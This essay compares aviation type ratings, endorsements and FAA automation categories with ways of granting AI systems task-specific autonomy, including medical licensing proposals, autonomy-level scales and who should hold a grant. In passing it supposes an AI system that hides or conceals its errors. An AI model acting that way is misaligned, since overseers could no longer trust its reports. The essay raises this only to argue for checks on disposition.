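# Pilot type ratings as a model for granting AI autonomy one task at a time

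## How aviation limits what each pilot may do

A type rating is an authorisation that an aviation regulator adds to a pilot's certificate after training and a test. It allows the pilot to command one type of aircraft, or one group of closely related variants. Airliners and business jets require a type rating, but most small private aeroplanes do not. Type ratings are part of a wider system in which regulators grant separate privileges for different kinds of aircraft and operation. A privilege is whatever a certificate or rating legally allows its holder to do. Pilots must pass a test for most privileges, and they lose the use of many if they do not fly often enough.

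The question is whether AI systems should get autonomy in the same way, one task at a time. A grant, the AI counterpart of a pilot's privilege, is permission for a named AI system to do a named task under stated conditions without a person approving each action. For instance, a company might let a system pay suppliers' invoices below a fixed sum, to accounts already on file, and pass everything else to a clerk. The company can approve that task without approving any others. But the system will often run on a general-purpose model, which can attempt many unrelated tasks. An Airbus captain can't switch to a Boeing mid-flight, but a model with an internet connection and a company login could do many things nobody approved.

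Whether aviation's method still works despite that difference depends on how the method works. The common belief that each aeroplane requires its own licence is about half right.

### The layers of a pilot's authority

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants pilots privileges in layers. For example, a hypothetical airline captain who commands Airbus A320s holds a certificate with a grade. She started as a student, then became a private pilot, which let her take friends flying but not charge them, and then a commercial pilot, which let her fly for pay. She now holds the top grade, the airline transport pilot certificate, which she needs to command a scheduled airliner of any make.

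Category is the broad kind of aircraft, such as aeroplane, helicopter or glider, and class divides a category by basic design, such as single-engine land or multi-engine sea. These definitions go back to *Personnel Licensing Standards* (1949), an amendment by the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote US air regulations. The captain learned on single-engine aeroplanes and later added the multi-engine class. She had to pass a flight test to add it, but the rule on added ratings in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft Ratings and Pilot Authorizations* set no minimum training hours and required no second written exam.

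Then comes the type rating. The current rule, in eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* (the eCFR is the US government's continuously updated edition of its regulations), requires one of the pilot in command of:

- any large aircraft, apart from balloons and airships;
- any turbojet-powered aeroplane;
- any powered-lift aircraft, which rises like a helicopter and cruises on wings;
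- any other aircraft that the FAA specifies when it certifies the design.

AOPA's *What's your type?* (2012), a guide from the US private pilots' association, explains that "large" means more than 12,500 pounds at maximum take-off weight. "Turbojet" includes turbofans but not turboprops, so a six-seat jet needs a type rating while a heavier turboprop may not. European rules, known as Part-FCL, also limit pilots to aircraft for which they hold a valid class or type rating.

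The US rule has exceptions. The FAA may let a pilot fly without the type rating for up to 60 days if it finds that operating limits can make the flight equally safe and the pilot shows that getting the rating first is impracticable. The flight must be a ferry, training or test flight inside the United States, with only essential crew on board. A pilot without the right rating may also fly solo once an instructor has trained her and signed her logbook. The rating limits also don't apply to an aircraft with an experimental certificate, as long as it carries no passenger. The FAA fairly consistently relaxes the requirement where pilots mostly risk themselves and keeps it where other people are on board.

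For many smaller aircraft the FAA requires an endorsement, a lighter requirement than a type rating. An instructor trains the pilot, finds her proficient and signs her logbook once. The endorsements in the eCFR include ones for aeroplanes with an engine of more than 200 horsepower, tailwheel aeroplanes, pressurised aircraft that can fly above 25,000 feet, and night vision goggles. Each covers every aircraft in the pilot's class that has the relevant feature. Occasionally the FAA sets requirements for a specific model instead. Under a special rule elsewhere in the eCFR, a pilot needs model-specific ground training and an instructor's sign-off before handling the controls of a Robinson R-22 or R-44, two light helicopters.

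The instrument rating covers a kind of operation, namely flying in cloud or poor visibility by reference to the instruments. The FAA issues it by category. The captain earned hers on a small propeller aeroplane, and it went with her to every other aeroplane she was entitled to fly, though not to helicopters. (Her airline transport certificate now includes the same privilege.)

The airline also decides when a pilot who has all the required ratings may carry passengers without an instructor beside her. The FAA approves the airline's training and the kinds of operation it may run. Some airlines have their pilots fly two types or variants during the same period, a practice called mixed-fleet flying. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), a research brief for aviation safety managers, describes FAA-approved programmes of this kind, which cap the time a pilot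 may go without flying either aircraft, typically at three months.

One trainee captain's career shows how these limits combine. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the Korean carrier Asiana Airlines hired him in 1994 with no flying experience. He served as first officer on Boeing 737s and 747s, became a 737 captain in 2005 and an A320 captain in 2007, and began training for the Boeing 777 in March 2013. By then he had more than 9,600 flying hours, over 3,700 of them in command, but he still had to complete ground school and a simulator course for the 777. According to Plane & Pilot, he held a separate type rating for each of the four aircraft. Even with the 777 rating, he had to fly his first trips with an instructor pilot. He had logged eight such flights, totaling 33.5 hours, when his aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers.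 The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, listed inadequate supervision by the instructor as one of the contributing factors.

### What carries over from one aircraft to another

The invented captain, then, may not command a Boeing 737, however many thousand hours she has on the A320. It is tempting to conclude that aviation treats competence as something that never transfers. It does not. Her instrument privileges hold for the 737 as for any other aeroplane, although the examiner will test her instrument flying again during the checkride, the practical test for the new rating. Her multi-engine class rating holds too, as do her old endorsements, and nobody sends her back to learn the theory of flight. Even the type-bound part is wider than a single model, since an A320 rating also covers the shorter A318 and A319 and the longer A321. (How far such a group can stretch before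 it stops being one type is a hard problem of its own, as the 737 MAX accidents made plain.)

The FAA credits some of a pilot's skills and knowledge broadly, some by aircraft feature or category, and some only by type. It credits skill at handling a particular large aircraft, and knowledge of its systems, only by type.

### Where type ratings came from

The boundaries between pilot ratings have changed over time, and not always because of accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Civil Air Regulations Amendment 20-26* (1941), effective on 1 January 1942, rated aeroplane pilots by class and horsepower range. An existing pilot who had recently flown five hours in a 220-horsepower single-engine aeroplane could receive a rating, without further test, for single-engine aeroplanes from 110 to 330 horsepower, or 50 per cent either side. The regulators were in effect assuming that a pilot's competence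 declines gradually as engine power moves further from what the pilot has flown.

The modern type rating dates from a US rule amendment that took effect on 1 May 1949. It introduced type ratings, previously called "make and model" ratings, for aircraft above 12,500 pounds. The Civil Aeronautics Board said that matching the International Civil Aviation Organization's common licensing standards, known as Annex 1, would let the United States oblige other member states to recognise its certificates. Annex 1 required pilots of aircraft above 12,500 pounds to hold a rating on the type if they carried passengers or flew for pay. The amendment includes no accident figures to support either the 12,500-pound threshold or licensing by type.

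The amendment's definition of a type was more thoughtful than the threshold. A type included all aircraft of the same basic design, even modified ones, unless a modification changed the handling or flight characteristics. This ties the boundary to what the pilot experiences at the controls, which is where an error would come from. The same amendment required 150 hours in command for an instrument rating, 50 of them cross-country, without specifying any particular aircraft.

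### Negative transfer

The best safety argument for making the captain start afresh on the 737 is negative transfer, in which habits from one aircraft or task cause errors in another. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) reviews the psychological research on it. The risk is highest when two tasks look alike but differ underneath. A task that is entirely unlike the old one doesn't trigger the old habits. If the two are nearly identical, most of what the person learned still helps, and the harm comes from the one or two places where it doesn't.

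There is little experimental evidence on whether flying one aircraft type worsens a pilot's performance on another. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies, and quote an older verdict that anecdotes are common and convincing experiments rare. One of the most relevant studies is by Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens, whose text PRISM reprints in part. They tested what they considered a worst case, in which pilots flew only one type for six months and then had to fly a second with no refresher on it. They chose manoeuvres where their analysis of the two aircraft predicted trouble, such as engine failures and missed approaches. Even so, they found only a few cases where the old aircraft had worsened performance on the new one, and noted that conventional statistical tests would have hidden many of those. The two types came from one manufacturer and shared many procedures,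 so the result is weak evidence about a move from Airbus to Boeing. Lyall and Wickens mostly recommended harmonising the procedures that differed, starting with engine failure on take-off.

Industry was even more confident. Learmount and Phelan's *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*, written when airlines were first trying mixed-fleet flying, reports Boeing's position that no evidence tied any serious accident to pilots moving between types. Boeing had a commercial interest in selling aircraft to airlines with mixed fleets, and its claim now looks less convincing.

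On 14 September 2008, a Boeing 737-500 operated by the Russian airline Aeroflot-Nord crashed on approach to Perm, killing all 88 people on board. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report*, the official investigation, the captain had more than 2,700 hours as co-pilot on the Tupolev Tu-134, a Soviet-built jet, and 1,190 on the 737. The co-pilot had more than 8,900 hours in all, but most were on the Antonov An-2, a slow biplane, and only 236 were on the 737. At night, with the autopilot off, the aircraft climbed from 600 to 1,300 metres, rolled completely over to the left and hit the ground.

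The Interstate Aviation Committee found that the crew, and especially the captain, had lost track of the aircraft's orientation. Its summary, *14 сентября Боинг-737-500 VP-BKO*, lists among the contributing causes a lack of skill in recovering with a "western" attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's bank and pitch, and notes that the Tu-134 and An-2 had a different kind. On the Western instrument, the horizon line tilts behind a fixed aeroplane symbol, while on the Soviet one the aeroplane symbol tilts against a level horizon. The two look similar because both show an angle between a symbol and a line, so a pilot who reads one as the other can roll the wrong way.

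The crash is not clean evidence, though, because AeroSafety World (2010) also reports a navigation programming error, a mismatch between the two throttles, poor crew coordination and weak basic handling. Nobody can say how much the instrument contributed. Still, 1,190 hours on the new type did not guarantee the new skill, and the tests did not catch the gap. The captain's last checkride, less than three months before the crash, was graded "Excellent".

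Flying several variants can also make errors harder to notice, even when pilots haven't picked up a wrong habit. In March 2009 an Emirates Airbus A340 took off from Melbourne with 275 people on board after the first officer typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The computed speeds and thrust were far too low, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before it climbed away. Neither the captain nor the first officer had noticed that the figures were wrong. Australian investigators, in a report that PRISM excerpts, suggested that mixed-fleet flying made the error harder to notice. A normal speed for one variant can be badly wrong for another, and pilots who fly them all may never learn which numbers suit which aircraft. The investigators were cautious about this explanation ("appears to"), and crews in earlier accidents had made the same data-entry error.

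Instructors see more negative transfer than experimenters do. Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, seven of them from commercial aviation. Several said that pilots under stress or surprise go back to old habits, and that changing aircraft may need extra training to unlearn things that used to work. One gave an example from within a single aircraft. Airlines drill pilots to abandon a take-off within about a second when an engine fails early in the run. He said 90 per cent of pilots also braked when a tyre burst, although a burst tyre halves the braking and leaves too little runway to stop. That figure is his recollection, and the interviewers found the ten experts through their own professional contacts and did not record the conversations. Pilots disagree about staying qualified in two aircraft. One wrote in Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two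 Aircraft* that he felt less confident in both whenever he kept up two, but acknowledged that others think it sharpens them.

The San Francisco crash is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. In 2013 *The Wall Street Journal* reported the idea that years of flying with Airbus automation had misled the trainee captain about the Boeing's autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. The NTSB's list of contributing factors includes the complexity of the Boeing system, poor documentation and training, bad communication and fatigue, but not habits from the A320.

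Together, this evidence supports specific training and testing on the points where two similar aircraft differ, but not the view that old experience mostly hinders pilots.

### What belongs to the type and what belongs to the person

The requirements described so far concern skill and knowledge that a pilot can have on one aircraft and lack on another. The FAA also sets requirements that don't depend on the aircraft. A captain must hold a current medical certificate, and an applicant for the airline transport certificate must be "of good moral character". The eCFR covers these requirements, along with alcohol and drug offences, in separate sections from type ratings. If the A320 captain fails her 737 checkride, she goes back to flying the A320. If she loses her medical certificate, she can't command either aircraft, and if she is convicted of a drug offence, she can lose every certificate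 she has.

| Requirement | Tied to | When the captain moves from the A320 to the 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling skill and systems knowledge (type rating) | The type | She trains and tests again |
| Airline's release to fly without an instructor | The type and the employer | She starts again under supervision |
| Instrument privileges | Aeroplanes in general | She keeps them |
| Medical fitness | The person | No change: one certificate covers both |
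| Good moral character | The person | No change: it went with the certificate |

The Perm crash involved both kinds of failure. Besides the unfamiliar instrument, FlightGlobal reports that investigators found alcohol in the captain's body and breaches of the rules on rest. More 737 training would not have fixed these two problems, because neither was specific to the 737. The checks on the pilot himself missed them, just as the checkride had missed the unfamiliarity with the instrument. The captain had passed a medical check about an hour and a half before take-off.

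AI systems have a rough equivalent of this split. Competence is how well a system does a given task, and disposition is how it tends to behave across tasks, for instance whether it is honest and follows its instructions. Competence at invoices may be a poor predictor of competence at contracts, much as skill in an A320 may be a poor predictor of skill in a 737. A tendency to hide mistakes would matter for both tasks. The type rating can be narrow because other rules already cover the pilot's conduct. A 737 examiner does not have to find out whether the candidate drinks before work or fakes her logbook, since other people check that for all aircraft. A grant of AI autonomy that copied only the type rating would lack those checks.

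## Deciding what kind of permission an AI system should get

Before a company lets an AI system pay invoices, it has to decide what kind of permission to give, and there are three existing models to copy. A regulator could certify the system as a device, the way it approves an autopilot or a heart monitor. It could license the system as a practitioner, the way a state licenses a nurse. Or the company could assign the system a general level of autonomy, such as "works alone but asks before anything unusual". The choice affects what testing the system needs, what happens when it changes, and who pays when money goes to the wrong account.

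Aviation has been automating parts of flying for decades, and its regulator treats the automation as equipment. The analogy with pilots seems to favour licensing instead, because a type rating is a kind of licence.

### Certifying the system as a device

The FAA approves aircraft designs and qualifies pilots through separate processes, and it approves autopilots through the aircraft process. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sets out principles for extending this approach to newer automation, including machine learning. It is a discussion document with proposed terms, not a rule. Its central idea is that designers automate specific tasks, not whole aircraft. The FAA considers the phrase "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements. It suggests breaking a large task such as navigation into smaller ones until it is clear what the machine does and what the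 pilot does.

Each automated task then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the system can do the task alone, whether the pilot must watch it, and whether the pilot could do the task instead. The FAA does not give an example for each category, so the examples below are illustrations.

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot with a task but cannot do it alone. A flight director shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly, but the pilot still moves the controls.
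- **Supervised** automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and stands ready to take over. An ordinary autopilot holding an altitude works this way.
- **Alternative** automation does the task with nobody watching, though perhaps not in all conditions, and the pilot does it the rest of the time. Automatic control of cabin pressure comes close, since pilots can switch to manual.
- **Autonomous** automation does the task with nobody watching and gives the pilot no means of doing it. On a modern jet engine the pilot chooses the thrust, but a digital controller meters the fuel, and the pilot has no manual alternative.

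Aviation already accepts full autonomy for some narrow tasks. The FAA requires autonomous automation to behave correctly and reliably in every possible operating condition, because nobody can step in. An engine controller can plausibly meet that standard, since it works from a short list of sensor readings and well-understood physics. The standard is harder to meet for a model that reads suppliers' emails, because its inputs are much more varied.

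The invoice system would count as alternative automation as long as a clerk could still make the payments. If the company lets its clerks go, or they forget how to do the work, the system becomes autonomous without anyone having approved it as such. The FAA notes that pilots who rely on automation may likewise lose the skills they need when it is unavailable.

The FAA warns against personifying automation: "Automation is a tool, not a person." It discourages words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead designers and pilots about what a system can do. It gives pilot ratings, including type ratings, only to humans, though new automation may add to what a pilot has to learn.

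Aviation gives type ratings to pilots, not aircraft, so its handling of capable machines can't justify giving type ratings to AI systems. A company that copied aviation literally would rate a clerk to supervise a particular AI payment system.

The FAA can treat automation as a tool partly because it expects the automation's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" to the pilot, and because a pilot is usually there to handle surprises. An engine controller only controls an engine. A general-purpose model is more like a pilot in that nobody can list everything it might do. Examiners have to sample its behaviour and restrict where it works, and type ratings are a tested way of doing that with people. They offer methods for testing and limiting an AI system, but they don't settle what legal form its permission should take.

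The best argument for the device route is that it works well when a product has a fixed purpose and one company is responsible for it. The FAA wants a single "system integrator" to take responsibility for the whole aircraft system, including ground stations and services from other companies. A firm that modifies a system can take over the original maker's responsibility for it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks.

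Generative models fit this route less well. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes products in which one company supplies the base model, another adapts it, and others provide plug-ins, so it is unclear who is accountable. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) adds that the FDA built its process for static products such as imaging algorithms, not for systems that keep changing. The FDA's current guidance also leaves some products outside the process. An emergency doctor who had joined an AI company explains in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that software no longer counts as a device if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. That exemption does not cover a system that works without a doctor.

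Some of these problems can be solved. A regulator could require one firm to answer for the finished product, whoever trained the model, much as the FAA requires an integrator. A manufacturer could freeze the model version so that the product no longer changes. The breadth of the model is harder to deal with. A certificate for paying invoices is evidence that the system can pay invoices, but not that it will leave the rest of the company's accounts alone. The certifier would have to examine the model together with the software that blocks it from doing other things.

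### Licensing the system as a practitioner

The case for a licence is strongest when a system needs judgement and will meet more situations than anyone can test. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, starts from this problem. Testers need to know that an ordinary machine will carry out commands faithfully, and that an autonomous one will also "dependably command itself". A system that learns after delivery may even respond differently to the same input a month later.

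Tate and colleagues propose that an authority license a system for specified missions and environments, under a specified concept of operations, meaning how people and the machine will work together. They compare this to a driver's licence, which doesn't cover buses or motorcycles. The authority would widen the licence as evidence accumulated, for instance by letting a drone that had performed well in light winds fly in stronger ones.

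The evidence takes the form of dependability cases, each with a claim, evidence for it, and an argument linking the two. For example, the claim that a drone will not hit obstacles might rest partly on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. Evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs about the software, experience in similar conditions and the developer's track record.

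Testers also need a standard of good behaviour and a way to score the system against it, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The oracle does not have to specify the best action in advance. For example, choosing a route across rough ground is difficult, but anyone can see that getting stuck is bad. A company may struggle to say which of two disputed invoices its system should pay first, but it knows that paying one twice is wrong.

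Tate and colleagues warn that when a check becomes a working part of a system, the check itself needs testing. Boeing's engineers built such a check into the 787 to detect misaligned data packets from the transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's position. The check was part of the software that handled misaligned packets, but the engineers set no performance standard for that software and did not monitor it in testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Similarly, a company that adds a fraud check to its invoice system would need to test the fraud check too.

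Under this proposal, testers would recheck a system periodically, after an upgrade, or when monitoring showed it drifting from the standard, and could narrow its licence as a result. Tate and colleagues admit that in 2016 engineers lacked much of what this required, including good ways to turn plain-language requirements into testable ones and to combine licences for separate components into a licence for the whole. Writing testable requirements is harder still for a general-purpose model, because testers can score "will not hit obstacles" much more easily than "will do nothing improper with the company's email".

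The most developed proposal to license AI comes from medicine, where Bressman and colleagues would license generative AI much as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI sets out the parallels, and the last column here adds the nearest equivalent for a pilot.

| Element | Human clinician | AI system | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, national exams, supervised training | Tests of defined competencies, then a supervised trial at accredited centres | Training, tests, first trips with an instructor |
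| Scope | Approved services, patient groups and degree of independence | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of independence, with supervision guidance for each function | Certificate grade, class and type ratings |
| Local approval | Hospital approves specific procedures and can suspend them | Hospital's AI committee checks the system on site, sets local limits and can switch it off | Airline's release to fly without an instructor |
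| Continuing checks | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, with clinical results reported to a board | Recency requirements |
| Discipline and liability | Board can fine, suspend, revoke or order retraining | Board can impose probation, require fixes, suspend or revoke, with liability depending on autonomy | Suspension or revocation by the FAA |

Local approval is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A national exam cannot show whether a system can handle one hospital's patients and records, just as a 777 rating did not show that the captain at San Francisco was ready to fly without an instructor. The proposal is weaker on disposition, because all the entry tests measure competence at defined functions and nothing in the proposal corresponds to the FAA's separate requirement of good moral character. A board could act on complaints that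 a system had concealed its errors, but only after the system was licensed.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel later made a more specific proposal. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic before receiving a licence for that setting, renewed every year or two. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician. Bergman argues that AI which only assists doctors is limited by the number of doctors, so only systems that do some work alone can make up a large shortage.

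Many doctors and patient groups object to licensing AI at all. The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* says its policy is that AI cannot be. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), from 11 organisations, objects on grounds of accountability, arguing that software has no professional duties and that AI companies are trying to avoid the liability that clinicians carry. The signatories want each prescription and diagnosis to be attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances.

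The main weakness of that demand, which the letter also identifies, is that review in a busy clinic can turn into rubber-stamping. A clinician who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may add little safety while still taking the blame. The signatories would require records of when clinicians override the AI, which would at least expose a reviewer who never does. But few overrides could also mean that the system is good.

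In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial published alongside the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are more sympathetic but have doubts about how the proposal would work. They call responsibility for the AI's decisions and liability for its errors "a thorny question", and are unsure whether anyone could build boards with enough expertise in medical AI. They also think some central regulation would still be needed to assess a model's potential for harm before its release. Penn LDI notes that under the proposal the FDA could keep that role, which would also spare developers from applying to 50 states. A product could therefore need both a device certificate and a licence.

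Another reason to license is that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists, as Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*. But that trust is only useful if the exam deserves it. A driving test for people can be short because the examiner may assume that any adult recognises a child in the road and would rather not crash, which nobody can assume about software. At the IAA Mobility trade fair in 2025, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) ran an "Autonomous Driver Licence", which TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* presents as a test in real traffic. The organisers' slides (TUM, 2025) describe the handover of the licence as symbolic and "PR-accompanied", and include an earlier check of each vehicle's automated functions by the testing company DEKRA. Doing the technical checks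 first is sensible, but it means that the safety evidence comes mostly from them.

### Assigning a level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from most involved to least: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. With the invoice system, a clerk acting as operator would pay the bills and ask the system for help. As a collaborator, she would divide the work with it and could take over at any point. As a consultant, she would leave it to plan and make the payments, and would give guidance when it asked. As an approver, she would hear from it only when it got stuck or needed approval for something consequential, such as paying a new supplier. As an observer, she could only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

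This scale is attractive because a manager can understand it without knowing anything about the model. It also treats autonomy as a design choice, so developers can make a very capable system ask permission at every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, roughly the capacity to take intentional actions, which depends on the system's tools. An agent with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a bank account might ask permission constantly.

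"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that a third party, which could be a government body, a non-profit or a company, issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at a given level and no higher, and the issuer would check this with private tests. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of them could invalidate it, although renewal after a minor change might be quick. This makes the certificate more like a type rating than the phrase "level of autonomy" suggests.

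A problem with the test Feng and colleagues propose is that it measures what an agent can do more than what its developer designed it to do. The tester starts with no human help, adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark, then assigns an autonomy level according to how much the agent needed. A capable agent designed to consult its user might pass alone and be rated fully autonomous, even though Feng and colleagues say capability and autonomy are separate. An issuer that wants to enforce a maximum level would need to test whether the agent stops and asks when it should, including when it could finish without asking.

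Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system acts only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks itself but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances. They do not consider A.5 a desirable goal, because the person loses control. They would make an exception only for a system with wholly contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment (it reliably does what people intend).

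Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also show why an autonomy level is not enough. They rate agents on three other dimensions, including efficacy, which is how much an agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. They note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment. For example, a system that recommends trades has far less efficacy than one that executes them. Two systems at A.4 could therefore carry very different risks if one sorts email and the other moves money.

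Engineers at ExxonMobil give each system two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*). Reviewers rate capability first, which sets the upper limit on permission. They then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even with a person fully in control, the system needs redesigning.

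Zheng and colleagues describe two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable enough for level four of five, where people set goals and limits but don't supervise each step. The company keeps it at level three, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could complete tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice, because a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues present these examples as evidence that their method works. The examples show that the company gave both systems less autonomy than their capability would allow, but they include no comparison of errors or accidents at different levels.

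Companies that build AI systems tend to describe autonomy as something to expand as confidence grows. Zheng and colleagues would let a system move up a level as the company gained experience and better ways to undo mistakes, and move back down if conditions changed, without repeating the capability assessment. They don't say how much experience is enough. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, told AP in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that it expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that doctors were still authorising every request in November 2026. A company has a commercial interest in giving its system more autonomy, so its own confidence is weak evidence that it should.

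Pilots' certificates have grades too, but a higher grade does not replace a type rating. Likewise, a high overall autonomy level should not replace permission for a specific task. If a company gave a general-purpose model level four autonomy overall because it paid invoices well, it would also be permitting the model to negotiate contracts. The FAA's four categories avoid this because they are in effect levels of autonomy for one task at a time, and permissions for AI should use levels the same way.

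### Who holds the grant

A pilot's certificate belongs to one identifiable person. An AI system's permission could belong to the base model, a particular version of it, the finished product with its tools, or the organisation that uses the product. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that in US healthcare it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. Naming a holder would settle some of these questions.

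If permission were granted to the base model, one review could cover thousands of products, but the reviewers wouldn't know whether someone would connect the model to a bank account. Bergman made a similar point about medicine, telling Penn LDI that clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer". Reviewers could still test the model's disposition, which may well carry over to every product built on it. Passing would be a condition for later permissions, as a medical certificate is for a pilot, but would not permit any particular task.

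Tying the grant to a model version shows which system the testers examined and when they need to examine it again. But a version number doesn't specify the tools or instructions, so the grant needs to name the whole product. Feng and colleagues' certificates work this way, and the approach is consistent with the FAA's demand for one integrator. The product's developer would then be responsible for whether it does the approved task under the approved conditions.

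The organisation using the product controls things its developer cannot, such as which accounts the system may use and whether a clerk reads its questions. Bergman says the deploying institution "carries real responsibility" under his proposal. He also says hospitals should test systems on their own patients, because a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere. An airline has a similar role with its newly rated captains.

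Suppose the invoice system pays a forged bill. If a clerk had to approve each payment, the system had no grant, and much of the blame would probably fall on her. If the vendor held the grant for the product, and the company had kept to the conditions, the company would have a strong claim that the product had failed at its approved task. If the company held the grant, it would bear the loss first and recover whatever its contract with the vendor allowed. Blaming the developer of the base model would hold it responsible for payment rules it had never seen. Liability would depend on local law and the contracts, but the holder of the grant is the natural place to start.

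According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and institution liable where the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, and developers liable as the AI gained independence, for example on lower-risk functions. This puts responsibility on whoever has most control over the outcome, but it also creates awkward incentives. A developer could reduce its exposure by keeping a nominal human supervisor in place, and a hospital could reduce its own by pushing for more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, hold that at the highest level of autonomy the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Zheng and colleagues are writing about systems that ExxonMobil runs in its own operations, while a hospital usually buys its systems from someone else.

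A third approach is to license the company that provides the service. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has drafted a model state law to do this. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that under version 2.1 of the draft, a company could diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case, and would have a provider–patient relationship with people who relied on it. That partly answers Public Citizen's complaint, because patients would know which company owed them a duty of care.

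The draft makes the licence very easy to get. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional two-year licence based on its own sworn statement. Aviation has no equivalent, since a pilot does not get a type rating when an examiner misses a deadline. An earlier draft, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), required a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule restricting what AI may do. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that an independent physicians' group wanted a trained person to remain as a safety check, while the institute's lobbyist argued that autonomous AI could help areas short of care.

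Those defaults are a fault in this draft, not in the idea of licensing a company. A company has a reason to be careful because it can be made to pay compensation and can lose revenue if its permission is withdrawn. Withdrawing a model version's grant stops that version from doing harm but penalises no one unless a company is answerable for it. The company using the invoice system is therefore the most workable holder of the grant, which should name the product, its tools and the model version. The company should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, since otherwise it could be answerable for payments made by an untested system.

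## Drawing the boundary of a single grant

Once a company holds a grant for its invoice system, it has to decide where the grant ends. Paying an ordinary bill from a regular supplier is clearly inside it, but a credit note, a bill in a foreign currency or a refund to a customer may not be. If the boundary is too narrow, clerks keep doing most of the work and testers start again for every small variation, but if it is too wide, the system will do work that nobody has checked it on.

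Aviation regulators face this problem whenever a manufacturer modifies an aircraft. They have a formal method for deciding whether pilots of the old version may fly the new one, and past accidents give some idea of where that method fails.

### How the FAA decides that two aircraft are the same type

US regulations treat a modified aircraft as the same type unless the changes affect how it handles or flies. Applying that rule takes judgement, and the FAA assigns it to a Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff who evaluate a particular aircraft. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (FAA, 2025), the current guidance for manufacturers, describes the method.

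The manufacturer names a base aircraft that pilots already fly and proposes how much extra training those pilots would need for the new one. The board tests the proposal, then gives the pair of aircraft one level from A to E for training and another for checking, the test that follows the training.

| Level | How the aircraft differ | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor changes that pilots can absorb by reading, such as an engine mount that vibrates more in descent | Revised manual pages or a bulletin | None at the time |
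| B | Systems that work in similar ways but that pilots need to understand | Lecture, video or computer tutorial | Oral or written exam, or a self-test |
| C | A single system or task that pilots need to practise, such as a new flight management computer | Interactive software or a device that reproduces the system | Demonstration on a similar device |
| D | Several skills that pilots must use together in real time | Flight training device or a simpler simulator | Partial proficiency check |
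| E | Large differences, usually in handling | The most realistic simulators, or the aircraft | Full proficiency check |

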